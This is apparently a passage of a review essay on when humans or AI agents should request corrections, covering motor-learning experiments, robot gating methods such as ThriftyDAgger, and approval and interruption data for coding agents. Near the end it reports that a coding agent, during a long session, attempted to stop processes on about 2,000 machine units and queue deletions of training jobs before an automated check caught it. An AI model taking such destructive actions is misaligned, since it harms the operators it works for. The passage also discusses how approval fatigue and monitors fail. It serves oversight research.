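McKay and colleagues combined 52 effects from experiments with 2,061 people and found an average advantage of choosing of 0.44 standard deviations. The average was 0.54 in published experiments but 0.003 in unpublished ones, such as student theses. The researchers then fitted a model of selective reporting and estimated that a non-significant result was only 6% as likely as a significant one to reach the analysis. Correcting for this reduced the overall average to 0.107. What people chose made no significant difference, as the motivational explanation predicts, but the corrected effect was so small that there was little to explain.

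McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2023), in *The combination of reporting bias and underpowered study designs has substantially exaggerated*, reanalysed the same data with 36 models of how results might be selected, giving more weight to the models that fitted better. The average advantage of choosing was 0.034, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.248. They estimated that the experiments had an average power of 6%. About 5% of experiments would find a significant difference by chance if choosing had no effect, so these experiments could barely detect anything. Even so, 48% of them reported a significant result. McKay and colleagues add that a lack of evidence for a benefit doesn't prove there is none.

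St. Germain, McKay and colleagues (2022), in *Exercising choice over feedback schedules during practice is not advantageous*, ran a much larger test with 228 people in six groups of 38. People had to swing an arm they couldn't see out by 40 degrees and back, reaching the turning point in 225 milliseconds. The choosers picked 24 of their 72 practice attempts for feedback, and each yoked learner got feedback on the same attempts as a chooser. In the first experiment, people heard either their exact error or only its direction, such as "too far". In the second, they heard only "hit" or "miss".

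The next day, without feedback, the choosers were ahead by 0.05 standard deviations across both experiments (90% interval −0.12 to 0.23). They didn't feel more in control or more motivated than the yoked learners, and they were no better at judging their own errors, so neither explanation gained support. However, the second experiment is a weak test of the informational explanation, because almost all the feedback was "miss", whichever attempts the choosers asked about. An attempt counted as a hit only if it was exactly right, which happened twice for distance and 14 times for timing in the choosers' roughly 2,700 attempts. The first experiment doesn't have this problem, and it put the choosers ahead by 0.03 standard deviations.

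The result for self-chosen physical help is similar. Williams and colleagues had 45 people trace a curve with a stylus. Before each of 12 blocks of practice, 15 of them could choose whether a spring-like force would pull the stylus back towards the line. This group took the help in 36% of blocks on average. A day later, they did not differ significantly from yoked learners or from people who had practised without the force.

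Among the learners who chose when to get help, those who took less did better afterwards. Williams and colleagues take this as evidence for self-control. A simpler explanation is that people who were already good at the task asked for less help. That would also explain why the amount of help made no difference among the yoked learners, who got the same amounts as the choosers regardless of how good they were. The choosers' result could also be chance, since only nine of them took little help and five took a lot.

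A coach therefore probably gains little by letting learners choose when to be corrected, but there is no sign that it does harm. These experiments mainly compare the learner's choice with a schedule that ignores how the learner is doing, so they don't show whether an attentive coach would choose better than the learner or the schedule.

### Why an agent's question is different

The human experiments don't settle whether artificial agents should ask for corrections. A policy has no motivation that being given a choice could improve, so asking can help it only by getting it information it lacks. Asking can also save the teacher's time, which those experiments didn't measure.

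Suppose the mug robot makes 1,000 runs and a wet mug starts to slip in ten of them. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the robot asks early enough for the supervisor to help.

| Who decides | Runs that take the supervisor's attention | Slips corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A schedule picks every 50th run | 20 | 0.2 |
| The supervisor watches everything and catches 90% of slips | 1,000 | 9 |
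| The robot asks in 80% of runs with a slip and 1% of the others | 18 | 8 |
| The robot asks in 1% of runs, whether or not there is a slip | 10 | 0.1 |

A robot that asks for help when it recognises a mistake gets nearly as many corrections as one under constant supervision, and needs about a fiftieth of the human attention. If it can't recognise its mistakes, letting it decide when to ask works no better than having it ask on a fixed schedule.

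St. Germain and colleagues' task may explain part of the human result, because nearly every attempt contained an error worth hearing about. It therefore can't have mattered much which 24 attempts a learner picked. The choice matters far more when a learner can learn something new from only one run in a hundred.

### From human-gated to agent-gated control

In robotics, a gate is the rule that decides whether the human or the policy is in control. In *HG-DAgger* (2018), the gate is the human expert's own judgement. If P is the set of states that the expert considers acceptable, then

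$$g(x_t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_t\notin P\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The human acts when g is 1, and the policy acts when g is 0. P exists only in the expert's mind, so no correction is given if the expert looks away. According to Welte and Rayyes, the human still decided when to give corrections in most methods in use by 2025.

The alternative is an agent-gated method, in which the robot decides when to ask the human for help. LazyDAgger (2021) used a second learned component to make this decision, partly to reduce how often control switched between the robot and the human. ThriftyDAgger (2021) added a budget for the human's time and two separate tests for when to ask. The novelty test uses an ensemble, a set of policies trained for the same task, to detect unfamiliar states. The risk test uses a learned estimate of Q to detect when the robot is unlikely to complete the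 task.

The two tests catch different problems, since an unfamiliar state can be harmless and a familiar one risky. The budget limits how sensitive the tests can be. If the supervisor can help on 5% of the robot's steps, for example, the system can set each threshold so that 5% of recent steps exceed it. The robot would then ask for help on 5% of steps if both tests always flagged the same ones, and on 10% if they never did. Unless the tests always flagged the same steps, the system would have to raise the thresholds to stay within the budget.

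Later methods are designed to use better warning signs. Diff-DAgger, designed for diffusion policies, applies the policy's training loss to the action the policy is about to take. If the loss is high, the action is unlike those in the training data, and the robot calls the human. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) instead uses a general-purpose model that estimates how far the task has progressed, partly so that it can work on new tasks without recalibration.

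A separate judge of progress can detect a lack of progress even when the policy's confidence is high, but only after something has gone wrong. *Reward-DAgger* tested failure detection on tasks in which the expert could consistently recover from common failures, so the results provide little evidence about irreversible errors, such as breaking a mug.

Systems built on language models can treat asking the user as an ordinary action. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot system with one tool for asking the user a question and waiting, and another for telling the user something without waiting. The robot might ask which of two similar objects the user meant, or whether it may touch something personal. It stores the answers as standing preferences so that it won't repeat the question. This saves time, but as with the coding agent's note that its user preferred action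 over confirmation, there is a danger that the robot will treat an answer about one object as permission for others.

### What limits a human supervisor

Some errors happen too fast for anyone to react. A mug that slips from a height of 45 centimetres hits the table in about 0.3 seconds, so a supervisor who takes half a second to press a button can't save it. Only a correction before the slip would help, which requires recognising the risk while everything still looks normal.

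How people judge that risk depends on what they expect of the robot. The later work on correction timing builds on a study by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people each supervised the block-placing robot arm for 64 attempts. The robot was on course to succeed in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half.

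People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust it and give it more time. When it moved by short, direct routes, people stepped in with 14% of the route still to go, compared with 5% for the incompetent robot. They also interrupted 9.8% of the attempts in which the competent robot would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the incompetent one. They missed 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures, compared with 2.8% of the competent robot's. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it has clearly failed.

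Each combination of competence and style of movement had only ten people. The timing comparison also treats every correction as independent, although many came from the same people, so it overstates how certain its result is.

The rates also indicate how reliably silence means that the robot is succeeding. In 64 attempts, the competent robot was heading for 16 failures. People missed about 0.4 failures and left about 43 successes alone. By this calculation, about 1% of uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with roughly 26% for the incompetent robot. Wang and colleagues instead report 7% for the competent robot and 4% for the incompetent one, and advise trusting silence less when the robot is competent, but those figures are hard to reconcile with their other rates.

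An hour with a robot that fails at least a quarter of the time doesn't show what happens over weeks with one that rarely fails. The best evidence on that comes from coding agents.

### How often people interrupt coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked for approval before each action by default. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

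People interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. In another 7%, the person had got enough help to carry on alone. A method that treats every interruption as evidence of an error would mislabel many of them.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of the agent's turns and objected after about 46%, for example by reporting a failure or asking for a change. People therefore usually wait until a coding agent has finished its turn before correcting it.

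The two sources disagree about how often the agent asks for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted. The developers they studied were early adopters who shared their work publicly, and their data come mostly from later in 2026, so the users, tasks and product may all have differed. Neither figure measures whether the agent asked at the right moments. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before an action.

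### When approval becomes a habit

Asking more often isn't necessarily safer, because people stop reading the questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the text of an approval request showed a clearly dangerous command.

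Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the command. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Still, the drop over a session is hard to dismiss and matches what researchers would expect from long, uneventful supervision. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests wear people down, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the check.

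Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers rejected just 6 commands that the check allowed.

A simple rule shows why the number of questions matters. (It is an illustration, and Anthropic doesn't propose it.) Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the time it would cost to repair, q the chance that the person notices the problem when asked, and c the time each interruption costs. Asking is worthwhile if

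$$p\,q\,L > c$$

Suppose a command has a 1% chance of wiping data that would take 50 hours to restore, and asking a person before running it takes two minutes of their time. If the person catches 90% of such errors, asking saves 27 minutes on average. If they catch 5%, it saves 1.5 minutes, less than the interruption takes. Each unnecessary question also makes the person slightly less likely to catch an error when there is one.

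Coding agents don't appear to consider how much an interruption disrupts the user. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) compared public information on five widely used systems and found none documented as taking this into account in a meaningful way. According to *Hedwig* (2026), current agents stop either because the software requires it, for example before every terminal command, or because the model requests input. Neither kind of stop is usually adapted to the user, and developers often learn how much control they want only after working with an agent for a while. *Hedwig* therefore proposes an agent that can move between levels of autonomy, with limits that the software enforces so they don't depend only on the model's interpretation.

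What the agent asks about seems to matter as well. Claude Code users rejected only 3% of individual commands but 39% of the plans it presented. Plans may contain more to disagree with. They also come up less often and describe an intention that a person can compare with their own.

### Rare critical actions under each arrangement

Feedback given on a schedule misses most rare events. A human supervisor would recognise many of them but may not be watching. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people who worked with a coding agent looked for answers to specific questions instead of following its whole run, and some cared mainly about the final result.

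Problems that don't show in the result are then easy to miss. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code that developers saved. The scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent had written almost all of the code, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. Users objected about equally often in both kinds of session, so their objections evidently didn't offset the difference. However, the projects may have differed in other ways.

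An agent that decides when to ask has the opposite weakness, because it may be confident and wrong. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude Code tried to stop processes on about 2,000 machine units and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. An agent that asks only when it is unsure would not have asked about these commands if it considered them a normal part of the job. The two tests in *ThriftyDAgger* can also miss confident errors.

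A fixed rule can cover some of this gap if it depends on the type of action rather than on the time or the agent's confidence. For example, the agent could always stop and ask before an action that nobody can undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, about 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, so an agent following this rule would ask roughly once every 125 actions. A person could take each question seriously at that rate, though a long session could still produce dozens.

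The rule works only for actions that look dangerous. In most of the decisive steps that Shen and colleagues found, the coding agent was only reading something, and no approval rule would stop it there. If the agent draws a wrong conclusion from what it reads, the first sign a person could notice is the plan based on that conclusion. It is therefore better to ask the person about the plan than about the commands that follow.
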